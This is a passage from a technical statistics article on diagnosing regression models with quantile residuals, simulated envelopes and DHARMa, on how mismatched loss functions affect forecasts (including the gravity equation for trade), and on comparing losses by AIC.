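Augustin and colleagues applied the method to prostate cancer in the Haut-Rhin region of France. Their data have 67,860 combinations of age group, year and place, and 96% of these have no cases. All three of their Poisson models seem to fail on normal Q–Q plots, and an analyst might wrongly conclude that the data need a distribution with extra zeros. But only the model without a year effect clearly fails against the simulated quantiles. Omitting the year also makes the fit much worse in a significance test (p <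 0.001).

The method also prevents the false alarm that occurs with absolute error. If the data follow a Laplace distribution, the simulated residuals have the same two humps as the observed ones, so the plot is straight.

This check does not help with yes-or-no outcomes. *QQ plots for gam model residuals*, in the documentation for mgcv, the R package that implements both shortcuts, explains that the outcome determines the sign of the residual and the fitted probability alone determines its size given that sign. In the earlier example of 100 cases with ten "yes" outcomes, the observed residuals are ten values of 2.15 and 90 of −0.46, and the reference distribution has the same values in the same proportions. The plot is therefore perfect even if the ten "yes" cases are the ten oldest people.

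### Simulated envelopes

The simulated envelope is an older method that also allows for the fitting of the model. unitquantreg's *(Half-)Normal probability plots with simulated envelopes*, a page of documentation for another R package, credits it to Atkinson (1981). The usual procedure is:

1. Simulate a new outcome for every observation from the fitted model.
2. Refit the model to the simulated outcomes.
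3. Compute the residuals of the refitted model and sort them.
4. Repeat, by default 99 times in this package.
5. At each rank, find the median of the simulated residuals and the limits of their middle 95%.

The analyst then plots the sorted observed residuals with these envelope limits. The horizontal axis can still show normal quantiles, because the envelope bends the same way as the residuals of a correct model. A half-normal version sorts the residuals by absolute value. It makes unusually large ones easier to see but hides skewness, because it discards the signs.

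The 95% applies to each rank separately. With 200 residuals, about ten will fall outside the envelope on average even if the model is correct, so counting any point outside it as a failure would reject far more than 5% of correct models. Residuals at neighbouring ranks also tend to be correlated, so the points outside the envelope often form a run that looks like a real bend.

Refitting takes most of the computing time. For a generalised linear model, 99 refits may take seconds, but for a machine-learning model that takes an hour to train, they would take about four days.

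### Quantile residuals

Dunn and Smyth changed the residual instead of the reference distribution. Let F(y; μ, φ) be the probability that the model gives to an outcome no larger than y. If the outcome is continuous and the model is correct, this probability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, a result known as the probability integral transform. Converting it to a normal quantile gives the quantile residual:

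quantile residual = Φ⁻¹{F(y; μ, φ)},

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. With the true parameters, the residual is exactly standard normal, however skewed the outcomes are.

In the earlier exponential example, a deviance residual of 1 corresponds to a cumulative probability of 0.905, so the quantile residual is 1.31. The adjusted deviance residual is close to this, at 1.33. So when the scatter is moderate, the quantile residual mainly corrects the leftover shift of the deviance residual for the continuous distributions in the exponential dispersion family.

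For discrete outcomes, F jumps at each possible value, so the probabilities are no longer uniform. Dunn and Smyth fill the gaps with a random draw. Let a be the probability of an outcome smaller than y, and b the probability of an outcome no larger than y. The randomised quantile residual is

Φ⁻¹(u), with u drawn uniformly between a and b.

Suppose a Poisson model predicts a mean of 0.5 and the count is 1. The probability of a zero is 0.607 and the probability of a zero or a one is 0.910, so u falls between these values. A draw of 0.8 gives a residual of 0.84, and other draws give residuals from 0.27 to 1.34. The last column of the table uses the midpoint of a and b instead of a random draw.

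| Count | Range of u | Range of the randomised residual | Deviance residual | Residual from the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0.607 | below 0.27 | −1.00 | −0.52 |
| 1 | 0.607 to 0.910 | 0.27 to 1.34 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.910 to 0.986 | 1.34 to 2.19 | 1.60 | 1.62 |

The ranges meet without gaps or overlaps, so the residuals of a correct model are exactly normal. But much of their variation is random noise. At a mean of 0.05, 95% of counts are zero, and the residual of a zero can be any value below 1.66.

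Dunn and Smyth simulated 60 binomial observations, each counting the successes in three trials. They made the log-odds of success follow a quadratic curve but fitted a straight line. The deviance residuals fell on four parallel curves, one for each possible count, which made it hard to see anything else. The quantile residuals clearly showed the missing quadratic term. After Dunn and Smyth added it, the quantile residuals scattered randomly, while the deviance residuals still lay on prominent curves.

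A second random draw gives different residuals for the same data and model. Dunn and Smyth therefore routinely plot four sets and ignore any pattern that does not appear in all of them. In a 196-cell table of fathers' and sons' occupations, the cells with the most negative residuals changed from one draw to the next. But the excess of large negative residuals remained, which indicated that the table had more small counts than the model implied.

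Repeating the randomisation matters most for small samples. *Double Probability Integral Transform Residuals for Regression Models with Discrete Outcomes* (Yang, 2024) shows two randomisations of the residuals from the same correct model that produce visibly different Q–Q plots. An analyst who saw only one plot could miss a fault in a model or find a fault that was not there. Significance tests have the same problem, because each randomisation gives its own p-value.

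### Avoiding the random draw

The simplest way to avoid the randomness is to use the midpoint between a and b, as *Factor copula models for non-Gaussian longitudinal data* (2024) does for repeated measurements on the same people. This makes the residuals reproducible but brings back the gaps. In the Poisson example, the three smallest residuals are −0.52, 0.70 and 1.62, so they are no closer to a continuous distribution than the deviance residuals.

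Yang's method uses differences between the predictions to fill the gaps. If the predicted mean varies continuously, so does the probability F(y; μ, φ), even though the count does not. This probability is not uniform, but one can estimate its distribution and apply a second probability integral transform. The calculation for observation i is:

1. Find aᵢ, the fitted probability of an outcome no larger than the observed one.
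2. For every other observation j, list its fitted cumulative probabilities and take the largest one that does not exceed aᵢ, or zero if there is none.
3. Average these values over all the other observations, and convert the average to a normal quantile if desired.

Suppose again that the prediction is 0.5 and the count is 1, so aᵢ is 0.910. Suppose also that the only other observations have predicted means of 0.1, 1 and 2. The largest cumulative probabilities that do not exceed 0.910 are 0.905, 0.736 and 0.857, respectively. Their average is 0.833, which gives a residual of 0.96. A real data set would have many more observations in the average. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the sample size, as in García Ben and Yohai's method.

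In Yang's simulations, the Q–Q plots of correct negative binomial models are close to straight with as few as 50 observations. Fitting a Poisson model to overdispersed counts gives an S-shaped plot. Binary outcomes need a modified formula because the cumulative probability at "yes" is always 1.

The method requires at least one continuous predictor, or categorical predictors with many combinations. Its residuals are also unsuitable for plots against predictors, because their distribution varies with the prediction even when the model is correct. To check the mean, Yang sorts the observations by some variable and compares the running total of the outcomes with the running total of the predictions.

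An example with 3,154 men, 255 of whom developed heart disease, shows why this second check is useful. Yang left age out of a logistic regression. The new residuals deviated only slightly from normality, and the randomised quantile residuals showed no problem. A standard test that compares predicted and observed cases in groups also detected no problem (p = 0.62). But when Yang sorted the men by age, the running totals clearly diverged. The model's probabilities could be right on average among men with the same values for the predictors in the model and still miss the effect of age, so a good overall distribution of residuals does not mean that a forecast uses all the available information.

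In *A goodness-of-fit test for regression models with discrete outcomes*, Yang, Genest and Nešlehová (2026) developed a formal test that needs no random draws or grouping of predictors. The R package *assessor* includes this test and the 2024 residuals.

### Residuals for complex models

Some models have no convenient formula for F. Models with random effects are a common example. They give each hospital, school or field site its own level and treat these levels as draws from a distribution. *DHARMa* (Hartig, 2026), the manual for an R package, describes a method that only requires simulating from the model. By default, the package simulates 250 values for each observation. The residual is the proportion of simulated values below the observed one, with a random draw to deal with ties. In the Poisson example, about 152 of the 250 values would be 0 and 76 would be 1, so the residual for an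 observed count of 1 would fall between about 0.61 and 0.91.

DHARMa residuals should be uniform between 0 and 1, though the package can convert them to normally distributed ones. A value outside the range of all the simulations gets a residual of exactly 0 or 1, however far outside it is. With 250 simulations, this happens to about 0.8% of continuous outcomes even if the model is correct. Hartig therefore recommends more simulations to anyone interested in the size of an outlier.

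The package also fixes the seed of its random number generator, so running the same code twice gives the same residuals. This makes the analysis reproducible but hides the variation that Dunn and Smyth's four plots show. An analyst can see that variation by changing the seed.

When a model has random effects, the analyst must choose whether to simulate those too. Conditional simulation keeps the estimated level of each hospital and draws new patients. Unconditional simulation also draws new hospital levels, which tests the model's structure as a whole, but the extra variation can hide faults in the outcome distribution. Residuals from the same hospital can also become correlated, which can cause false alarms. In version 0.5.0, released in June 2026, Hartig changed the default to conditional simulation, so the same model can give a different result than before, especially in dispersion tests.

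Simulated data sets can also test features that a Q–Q plot does not isolate, such as the proportion of zeros. In an example from *Residual checking*, a guide to the spatial modeling package sdmTMB, 52.7% of the observed counts are zero, compared with 29.3% in data simulated from a Poisson model and 52.5% in data simulated from a negative binomial model. This comparison shows the Poisson model's shortage of zeros more directly than a bent Q–Q plot would.

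As with deviance residuals, a model that passes the overall check can still have faults. Hartig includes data from a 2014 study of 92 US hurricanes, which claimed that hurricanes with more feminine names kill more people. The general DHARMa plot of the study's negative binomial model shows no significant problem. But the residuals show a pattern when plotted against property damage, and the yearly residuals are correlated over time. Hartig writes that correcting these faults often makes the effect of the name statistically insignificant.

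### Blind and automated reading

Any of these residuals can still mislead someone who expects to find a pattern. The lineup protocol, which Li and colleagues used in their experiment, reduces this risk by placing the real plot among 19 simulated ones and asking a viewer who has not seen it before to choose the most unusual. If the model is correct, the viewer has a 1 in 20 chance of choosing the real plot, so a correct choice has a p-value of 0.05.

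This takes too much human effort for hundreds of models, so the same group trained a neural network to assess the plots. *Automated residual plot assessment with the R package autovi* (Li, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes the software. The group trained the network on simulated linear regressions, some with curves, unequal spread or non-normal errors. For each plot, the network estimates how far the residuals' distribution is from the one expected under a correct model. The package then makes the same estimate for plots simulated under the fitted model, and the p-value is roughly the proportion of them with an estimate at least as large as the real plot's.

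In one example, the spread of the residuals seems to narrow at high fitted values, but only because there are few observations there. The score is 1.53, with a p-value of 0.25, so the package doesn't flag a fault. For a straight-line model of cars' stopping distances, the score is 3.16, with a p-value of 0.04. *Automated Assessment of Residual Plots with Computer Vision Models* (Li, Cook and colleagues, 2024) found in simulations that the network was less sensitive than conventional tests but more sensitive than human viewers. Lower sensitivity helps only if the missed faults don't matter for the forecast, and the network has no information about that.

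The 2026 paper extends the method to a Poisson model by simulating counts, refitting the model and plotting the Pearson residuals. With 300 observations, the network detected a missing quadratic term. The p-value can still be valid even though the network was trained on normal regressions, because the simulated plots also come from the Poisson model. But the network may be worse at detecting faults specific to counts. Its input is a plot of residuals against fitted values, so it doesn't replace a Q–Q plot.

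### Needing a full distribution

The methods based on the model's own distribution need either simulated outcomes or the probability F, and a loss function alone may provide neither. For example, minimising the gamma loss gives the predicted means but not the dispersion φ. A wrong φ matters little on a normal Q–Q plot of deviance residuals, because it changes only the slope, but it changes the probabilities used to compute quantile residuals. With a gamma prediction of 10 and an outcome of 20, the quantile residual is about 2.1 if φ is 0.16 and about 2.9 if φ is 0.08. Underestimating φ can therefore make ordinary outcomes look like outliers.

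Quasi-likelihood fits a model from its mean and variance function alone, without specifying a distribution. Analysts often use it for overdispersed counts, with a variance of φμ. DHARMa excludes such models because it cannot simulate from them. For these models mgcv uses a normal Q–Q plot, which again compares the residuals with a distribution they may not follow even when the model is right.

Choosing a distribution makes the checks possible but adds an assumption. The negative binomial, a common choice for overdispersed counts, usually has variance μ + μ²/θ, with θ constant. If the variance is 16 at a mean of 10, then θ is 16.7, and the variance at a mean of 100 is 700. Quasi-likelihood with φ = 1.6 also gives a variance of 16 at a mean of 10, but gives 160 at a mean of 100. If the negative binomial model fails a check, the cause may therefore be the added assumption, even if the quasi-likelihood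 model has the right variance function.

Weights can cause the same difficulty. If an analyst multiplies each observation's log-likelihood by a weight, the result may not correspond to any distribution that software can simulate. Hartig gives no general recommendation for this case, because the right treatment depends on what the weights mean.

### The effect of estimated parameters

Quantile residuals are exactly normal only when computed with the true parameters. Like deviance residuals, they are a little too small when the parameters are estimated from the same data. Scudilio and Pereira measured this in simulated gamma regressions with 15 observations and three coefficients. The variance of the quantile residuals averaged 0.80 instead of 1 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 across observations.

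The average variance of the quantile residuals agrees with the leverage formula. With three coefficients and 15 observations, the average leverage is 3/15 = 0.2, so the expected average variance is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Dividing each quantile residual by √(1 − h), where h is its leverage, raised the average variance to 1.00.

For some tests, estimating the model's parameters from the data changes the correct threshold even in large samples. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which DHARMa uses to check uniformity, measures the largest gap between the observed and expected cumulative distributions. Its usual 5% threshold is about 1.36/√n in large samples. But if the data are normal and the analyst has estimated their mean and standard deviation, the correct threshold is about 0.89/√n. With the usual threshold, the test would reject a correct model much less than 1% of the time and would miss many wrong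 ones. The Shapiro–Wilk test avoids this problem because it doesn't require a known mean or standard deviation.

For count models with extra zeros and random effects, estimating the parameters can have little effect on whether the residuals are normal. Bai, Dong and colleagues (2021) simulated such models in *Randomized quantile residuals for diagnosing zero-inflated generalized linear mixed models* and found that normality tests rejected correct models at close to the intended rate. They still advise checking each type of model by simulation, because the theory guarantees normality only at the true parameters.

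Refitting the model to each simulated data set corrects for estimation more generally, because fitting then shrinks the simulated residuals as it does the real ones. Atkinson's envelope does this, and Yang and colleagues use a bootstrap for their 2026 test because its reference distribution depends on unknown parameters. The simulations in mgcv, and those in DHARMa by default, keep the fitted parameters fixed. Skipping the refit makes little difference for the prostate cancer models, which have a few coefficients and 67,860 observations. With 15 observations, bands simulated without refitting would be noticeably too wide, so a wrong model could more easily pass.

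## What a mismatched loss costs the forecast

How much a failed residual check matters depends on what the analyst wants to forecast. A loss that assumes the wrong distribution can still give correct forecasts of the mean, although it may need more data. Forecasts of intervals and rare extremes need the right distribution. Some losses target a quantity other than the mean, and more data does not correct that.

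### The mean under a wrong distribution

Suppose a model predicts the mean with a formula such as μ = exp(a + bx), and the true means follow this formula for some values of a and b. Minimising any loss from the exponential dispersion family then gives coefficients that approach the true ones as the data grow, whatever the distribution of the outcomes. Gourieroux, Monfort and Trognon established this in 1984 for linear exponential families, in which the log-likelihood is linear in the outcome, apart from terms that do not involve the mean. The normal, Poisson, gamma and inverse Gaussian distributions qualify once φ is fixed. *Pseudo Maximum Likelihood Methods* (Monfort, Trognon and Gourieroux, 1984), a companion paper on count data, showed that Poisson models with an extra, unknown source of error need no assumption about the distribution of that error.

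The reason lies in the equation that determines a coefficient β. Setting the derivative of the total loss to zero gives

Σ [(y − μ)/V(μ)] × ∂μ/∂β = 0.

The outcome appears only in the error, y − μ. At the true coefficients, this error averages zero for every combination of predictors. The factors that multiply it depend only on the predictors and the coefficients, so the whole sum also averages zero, even if a wrong V(μ) changes the weight of each error. This holds for gamma, lognormal or any other outcomes with a finite mean.

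The unit deviance leads to the same conclusion. If μ is the true mean and m is any other forecast, then for all these losses

average of d(y, m) = average of d(y, μ) + d(μ, m).

The last term is zero only when m = μ, so the true mean always has the lowest expected loss. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2011) calls losses with this structure Bregman functions and explains that, under mild conditions, they are the only losses for which the mean minimizes the expected loss for every distribution.

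A wrong dispersion doesn't change the estimated coefficients either, because a constant φ cancels from the equation used to estimate them. *Inference in generalized linear models with robustness to misspecified variances* (2022) covers the harder case in which φ varies between observations in an unknown way. The estimates still converge to the true coefficients if the formula for the mean, including the link function, is correct.

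### When the formula for the mean is wrong

Without a correct formula, each loss leads to a different compromise. Suppose x is 1 or 10 equally often, and the true means are 1 and 20. An analyst assumes that the mean is βx, which cannot match both. With unlimited data, the four losses give these forecasts:

| Loss | Fitted β | Forecast at x = 1 (true mean 1) | Forecast at x = 10 (true mean 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
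| Squared error | 1.99 | 1.99 | 19.9 |
| Poisson | 1.91 | 1.91 | 19.1 |
| Gamma | 1.50 | 1.50 | 15.0 |
| Inverse Gaussian | 1.09 | 1.09 | 10.9 |

Squared error gives forecasts that almost match the large outcomes but are double what they should be for the small ones. The inverse Gaussian loss does nearly the reverse. The two losses will keep giving different forecasts unless the formula is corrected, and which is the better compromise depends on which errors matter more.

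Car insurers, for example, usually assume that expected claims are proportional to the time a car is insured, so half a year should bring half the claims. *Varying risk exposure in auto insurance* (2026) proves that the usual estimates converge to the true coefficients only if this proportionality holds. Changing the weights, the dispersion or the variance function does not fix a wrong assumption about exposure.

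### The cost in precision

Even when the formula for the mean is right, a poor choice of V(μ) makes the estimate less precise than the data allow. Suppose again that x is 1 or 10 equally often, but that the mean really is βx and the variance is proportional to the squared mean, as the gamma loss implies. Each observation then gives an estimate of β, the ratio y/x, and all these ratios have the same variance. With one observation at each value of x, the estimate of β under any of the losses is a weighted average of the two ratios. The table takes the variance of a single ratio as 1.

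| Loss | Weight on the ratio at x = 1 | Weight on the ratio at x = 10 | Variance of the estimate of β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| Poisson | 1/11 | 10/11 | 0.83 |
| Inverse Gaussian | 10/11 | 1/11 | 0.83 |
| Squared error | 1/101 | 100/101 | 0.98 |

With n pairs of observations, all four variances are divided by n, so their ratios stay the same. Matching the gamma loss's precision takes 67% more data with the Poisson or inverse Gaussian loss, and 96% more with squared error. Squared error is almost as imprecise as discarding every observation at x = 1. In general, the most precise loss for the mean is squared error weighted by the inverse of the true variance, which *The Efficiency Gap* (2020) describes as a classical result. A deviance loss with the right V(μ) uses the same weights.

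The differences disappear if the model has a separate mean for each group. V(μ) is then the same for every member of a group and cancels, which leaves Σ(y − μ) = 0 within the group, so the forecast is the group's average under all four losses. The choice of loss therefore matters most when the model uses a formula through which one part of the data affects the forecasts for another.

Delong and Wüthrich (2024), in *Isotonic regression for variance estimation and its role in mean estimation*, give an example in which the loss of precision is large. They simulated 20,000 lognormal insurance claims with known means. The variance grew like the square of the mean for small claims and like its cube for large ones. A gamma model missed the true means by up to about 30% in either direction, and other Tweedie powers also did poorly. The researchers then estimated the variance function from the data:

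1. Fit the gamma model and compute the squared errors, corrected for leverage.
2. Fit a curve to the squared errors that can only rise with the prediction.
3. Refit the model with this curve as its variance function, and repeat.

The errors in the means fell to between about −2% and +1%. With 100,000 claims, the gamma model's errors shrank to roughly 10%, as the 1984 result predicts, but were still far larger than the improved model's. Each figure comes from a single simulated data set, so another draw would give somewhat different errors.

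### Misleading standard errors

A wrong variance function also hides the drop in precision. Standard software treats V(μ) as correct when it computes the variance of a coefficient, and estimates only φ from the data. In the example with x equal to 1 or 10, this calculation gives about 0.50 in large samples for all four losses, so they all seem equally precise. A nominal 95% confidence interval for β would contain the true value about 87% of the time with the Poisson or inverse Gaussian loss, and 84% of the time with squared error.

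Robust (or sandwich) standard errors solve this problem in large samples by using the observed squared errors instead of the variance φV(μ) that the model implies. They correct the stated uncertainty but do not make the estimate more precise.

### Losses with a different target

The 1984 result does not cover absolute error. The estimating equation for absolute error contains only the sign of each error, so minimizing it balances the number of outcomes above and below the forecast, which makes the forecast a median. If costs are lognormal and their logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.8, the median is 27% below the mean.

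Transforming the outcome changes the target as well. Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2026), in *Variable transformations in consistent loss functions*, work out the targets for general transformations. When an analyst applies squared error to g(y) and g(forecast), the best forecast is the value whose transform equals the average of g(y). For the same lognormal costs, this gives the following targets:

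| Loss | Target | Target divided by the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, Poisson, gamma, inverse Gaussian | Mean | 1.00 |
| Squared error on square roots | Squared average of the square roots | 0.85 |
| Squared error on logarithms | Geometric mean | 0.73 |
| Absolute error | Median | 0.73 |
| Absolute percentage error | Median after weighting each outcome by 1/y | 0.38 |

The last row matters in practice because absolute percentage error was the most common measure in three of the four business surveys that Gneiting cites, with 44% to 52% of respondents using it. With data like these, a company that chose its demand forecasts by this measure would plan for well under half the average demand.

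Gneiting also simulated a volatile asset whose median value each day is 0.455 times its mean. A forecaster who always predicted 0.05, a twentieth of the asset's long-run average, had a slightly lower mean absolute error than one who predicted the true mean every day (0.96 versus 0.97).

If the loss targets a constant fraction of the mean, multiplying every forecast by one number corrects the error. If the fraction varies with the predictors, the fitted effects of those predictors are also wrong.

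### Trade flows and the logarithm

*The Log of Gravity* (Santos Silva and Tenreyro, 2006) argues that economists had long made this second kind of error in studies of international trade. The standard model, the gravity equation, expresses expected trade between two countries as a product of powers of their economic sizes and the distance between them. Each exponent is an elasticity, the percentage change in trade for a 1% change in the predictor. Researchers usually estimated the elasticities by taking logarithms and minimising squared error.

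Trade can be written as y = μη, where the random factor η has a mean of 1. Then ln y = ln μ + ln η, and the regression recovers the elasticities only if the average of ln η is the same for all pairs of countries. For a lognormal η with variance σ², that average is −½ ln(1 + σ²). If the variance of trade equals its mean, σ² is 1/μ, and the average of ln η is −0.35 when mean trade is 1 but −0.05 when it is 10. The average logarithm of trade therefore rises faster than the logarithm of mean trade, and the regression exaggerates the elasticities.

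Santos Silva and Tenreyro proposed the Poisson loss instead. Its estimating equation does not require counts, so it can be applied to trade values. They simulated 10,000 data sets for each of four variance patterns. Each data set had 1,000 lognormal outcomes that depended on two predictors. The table gives the average error in the first coefficient, whose true value is 1, with the standard error in brackets.

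| True variance | Log regression | Squared error | Poisson | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.390 (0.039) | 0.000 (0.008) | 0.000 (0.016) | 0.013 (0.068) |
| Equal to the mean | 0.211 (0.030) | 0.000 (0.033) | 0.000 (0.019) | 0.004 (0.043) |
| Equal to the squared mean | 0.000 (0.032) | 0.235 (3.066) | −0.005 (0.091) | 0.000 (0.041) |
| Mean plus a multiple of its square | 0.133 (0.039) | 0.351 (7.516) | −0.007 (0.103) | 0.003 (0.057) |

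The outcomes never followed a Poisson or gamma distribution, yet both losses estimated the coefficient with little bias. Squared error is also consistent in theory, but 1,000 observations were far too few in the last two rows. In the third row, where the gamma loss has the right variance function, the Poisson loss would need about five times as much data to match its precision. Log regression is the best method there because it uses the true distribution, but the gamma loss would need only about 1.6 times as much data to match it. In that row, the wrong variance function reduces precision much more than the wrong shape does.

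Rounding can also affect how well a loss performs, in addition to the variance function. When the researchers rounded the outcomes to whole numbers, as is often done in official statistics, the gamma loss overestimated the first coefficient by 0.11 to 0.17, and the Poisson loss overestimated it by about 0.02. Rounding turns many small values into zeros, which distorts the means of the observations that the gamma loss weights most heavily.

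For real trade among 136 countries in 1990, log regression gave a distance elasticity of −1.17, so doubling the distance would cut trade by 56%. The Poisson estimate was −0.78, a cut of 42%. Log regression also implied that countries with colonial ties trade almost 45% more, while the Poisson fit showed no significant effect. Log regression has to omit the 48% of country pairs with no recorded trade, but this does not explain the gap, since the Poisson elasticity barely changed when those pairs were left out. A test for errors in the formula for the mean rejected the log model but not the Poisson one.

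### The later debate

In *The Log of Gravity at 15*, Santos Silva and Tenreyro (2022) reply to critics that having many zeros does not worsen the Poisson loss's performance if the formula for the mean is right, and they cite later simulations with a very high proportion of zeros. They also reject the argument that overdispersed data require a negative binomial model. They say overdispersion has no clear meaning for trade, because the relation between the variance and mean of trade depends on the currency unit. A negative binomial fit can therefore give different elasticities in dollars and in thousands of dollars. They concede that the error from log regression is small in many applications.

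In 2006 they tested whether the variance of trade was proportional to its mean and did not reject the hypothesis (p = 0.115). By 2022 they considered such tests pointless for gravity equations, because only the Poisson loss remains reliable when the model has many separate terms for exporters, importers and pairs of countries. A fan shape in the residual plot would therefore not persuade them to switch from the Poisson loss. They still recommend testing the variance function for other kinds of model.

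A more basic objection is that the formula for the mean may be wrong. Munroe, Newton and Shah (2026), in *Heterogeneous Elasticities, Aggregation, and Retransformation Bias*, agree that log regression targets the geometric mean. When they re-estimated 50 published results with a flexible method, the elasticity of the mean differed significantly from the log-regression estimate in 19. But they also argue that the Poisson estimate is inconsistent when people or firms respond differently. Suppose that when the share of income people keep after tax rises by 1%, one taxpayer's income of 1,000 grows by 0.3% and another's income of 10,000 grows by 0.1%. Their elasticities average 0.2, but their total income grows by only 0.12% because the richer taxpayer counts for more. These weights shift as the tax rate changes incomes, so no constant elasticity describes the total. This does not contradict the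 1984 result, which assumes a correct formula for the mean.

Extreme outcomes can also make estimates look more precise than they are. Egger, Ji and Wang (2026), in *PPML and Heavy-Tailed Trade and Factor Flows*, estimate that trade, migration and foreign investment have such heavy tails that their variance is probably infinite. The Poisson estimates still converge, but more slowly. With a tail index of 1.5, halving the error takes eight times as much data instead of four. Robust standard errors also fail, because they rely on a finite variance. Egger, Ji and Wang instead use a bootstrap that repeatedly refits the model to samples smaller than the full data set. Its confidence intervals are about 2.3 to 2.7 times as wide as the robust ones, often wide enough to make a conventionally significant effect insignificant.

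### Intervals and extremes

A forecast can have the correct mean and variance and still give wrong intervals. In the earlier example, costs are lognormal and their logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.8. The table compares that distribution with three others that have the same mean and variance, and gives each percentile as a multiple of the mean.

| Distribution | 95% point | 99% point | 99.9% point |
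|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.6 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| Gamma | 2.9 | 4.4 | 6.5 |
| Inverse Gaussian | 2.8 | 4.7 | 7.8 |
| Lognormal (true) | 2.7 | 4.7 | 8.6 |

At the 95% point, the four distributions nearly agree, and the gamma is slightly too high. Further out, the gamma is too low. An insurer that held reserves up to the gamma's 99.9% point, 6.5 times the mean, would expect one claim in 1,000 to exceed them, but about three would. If it used the normal's 99.9% point instead, about 17 in 1,000 would. The normal also puts the lower end of a central 95% interval at −0.86 times the mean, although a cost cannot be negative.

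The inverse Gaussian comes closest in the far tail, and its Q–Q plot can look nearly straight, but its variance function is wrong for these costs. Suppose half the predictions are 500, half are 50,000, and all are correct. The usual estimate of φ then implies standard deviations of about 336 for the small predictions and 336,000 for the large ones, while the true values are 473 and 47,000. Upper limits based on this model would be too low for small claims and far too high for large ones.

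An analyst can keep the fitted means and estimate the spread separately, for example with the rising curve that Delong and Wüthrich use. Choosing the shape of the tail is harder. A sample of 1,000 claims has, on average, only one beyond the true 99.9% point, so a forecast at that level depends mostly on the assumed distribution.

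## Comparing losses on the training data

An analyst without held-out data can compare losses by how well each one fits the training data. A numerical criterion can also distinguish between two losses whose Q–Q plots look equally straight. The criterion has to put every loss on the same scale, which the deviance does not do.

### Why deviances are not comparable

Each deviance measures the distance from a different perfect fit, in different units. The table gives the unit deviance for a predicted cost of $10 and an actual cost of $20, first with amounts in dollars and then in thousands of dollars.

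| Loss | Deviance, dollars | Deviance, thousands of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 100 | 0.0001 |
| Poisson | 7.73 | 0.0077 |
| Gamma | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Inverse Gaussian | 0.05 | 50 |

The inverse Gaussian has the lowest deviance in dollars and the highest in thousands of dollars, even though the forecast and the outcome are the same. Goldburd and colleagues therefore allow comparisons of deviance only between models that assume the same distribution and use the same records. Adding a predictor can easily break the second condition, because most software drops records with missing values.

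Dividing the deviance by the dispersion φ does not help compare losses. If the analyst estimates φ as the total deviance divided by n − k, the scaled total is n − k for every loss, however badly the loss fits.

### The full log-likelihood

The remedy is to compare the log-likelihoods of the outcomes, with every constant included. The usual criterion is the Akaike information criterion,

AIC = −2 × log-likelihood + 2k,

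where k is the number of estimated parameters and a lower value is better. The 2k compensates for the tendency of extra parameters to improve the fit to the training data even when they are useless. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) uses k ln n instead. If the losses have equally many parameters, the penalties cancel and both criteria give the same ranking.

Goldburd and colleagues mention that some packages compute AIC from the deviance instead of −2 × log-likelihood. This is harmless for choosing predictors under one distribution, but the resulting AICs cannot be compared across distributions, just as deviances cannot.

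The saddlepoint approximation shows what the deviance leaves out. For a loss with Tweedie power p and positive outcomes, using the best-fitting φ gives

−2 × log-likelihood ≈ n [ln(average unit deviance) + p × (average of ln y) + 2.84].

Switching from dollars to thousands of dollars changes the first term by a different amount for each p. The second term offsets these differences, so every loss's total changes by the same amount and the ranking stays the same.

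For the gamma distribution, the approximation overstates the log-likelihood by about φ/12 per observation, which adds up over a large data set. Comparisons should therefore use the exact gamma density.

### Shape and variance in one number

The lognormal counterexample from the discussion of residual plots is a useful test of AIC, because the gamma loss has the right variance function there and the inverse Gaussian loss has the wrong one. With 1,000 claims, the expected results are:

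| Predictions | Loss with the lower AIC | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | Inverse Gaussian | 84 |
| Half 500, half 1,000 | Inverse Gaussian | 25 |
| Half 500, half 50,000 | Gamma | 1,536 |

AIC depends on how well both the shape and the variance function fit. The inverse Gaussian is closer to the lognormal in shape, and this outweighs its wrong variance function until the larger prediction is about 2.3 times the smaller. Below that ratio, an analyst who only needs the mean but chooses by AIC would pick the less precise loss, as with the Q–Q plot. In the first row, the saddlepoint formula would put the gamma ahead by 17, reversing the choice.

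### Transformed and grouped outcomes

A model of ln y needs 2 Σ ln y added to its AIC before it can be compared with a model of y. The density of y is the density of ln y divided by y, because the log transformation stretches the scale unevenly. The factor 1/y is the Jacobian of the transformation. Software that fits ln y as an ordinary outcome leaves 2 Σ ln y out of the AIC.

Suppose the 1,000 lognormal claims all have a mean of $1,000. The lognormal model's correct AIC is 101 lower than the gamma model's. Without the Jacobian, it seems to be 13,276 lower if the costs are in dollars and 539 higher if they are in thousands.

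For counts, a Poisson model gives the probability of each whole number, whereas a gamma or normal model gives a density, so their likelihoods are not directly comparable. The analyst can compare them by converting the density into the probability of an interval, such as 2.5 to 3.5 for a count of 3. Quasi-likelihood models have no AIC because they do not specify a distribution.

Delong, Lindholm and Wüthrich (2021), in *Making Tweedie's compound Poisson model more accessible*, point out that a gamma model has the same coefficients whether it is fitted to individual claims or to each policy's average claim, weighted by the number of claims. But the log-likelihoods and the estimated dispersion differ, so AIC can select different predictors in the two cases.

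### Squared or absolute error: the 0.760 rule

For some pairs of losses, the likelihood comparison reduces to a simple rule. Let s be the root-mean-square residual from a squared-error fit, and m the mean absolute residual from an absolute-error fit. These are also the best-fitting scales of the normal and Laplace distributions. The average log-likelihood per observation is

−ln s − ½ ln(2π) − ½ for the normal, and −ln m − ln 2 − 1 for the Laplace.

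The Laplace value is higher when

m/s < √(π/(2e)) = 0.760.

Both models have the same number of parameters, so AIC gives the same rule. In large samples, the ratio is 0.798 for normal data and 0.707 for Laplace data. Under a large-sample approximation, the rule picks the wrong loss about 4% of the time for normal data and 7% for Laplace data when there are 100 observations. With 20 observations, the error rates are roughly 21% and 25%.

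The rule assumes that the errors have the same spread at every prediction. If half of them are normal with a standard deviation of 1 and half are normal with a standard deviation of 0.1, the ratio is 0.62. The rule then points to absolute error, although weighted squared error would be the right loss.

The rule also doesn't account for whether the forecast should be the mean or the median. Exponential data have a ratio of 0.69, but an insurer that switched to absolute error because of that ratio would forecast the median, 31% below the mean. The rule is therefore safest for symmetric errors, where the mean and the median are equal.

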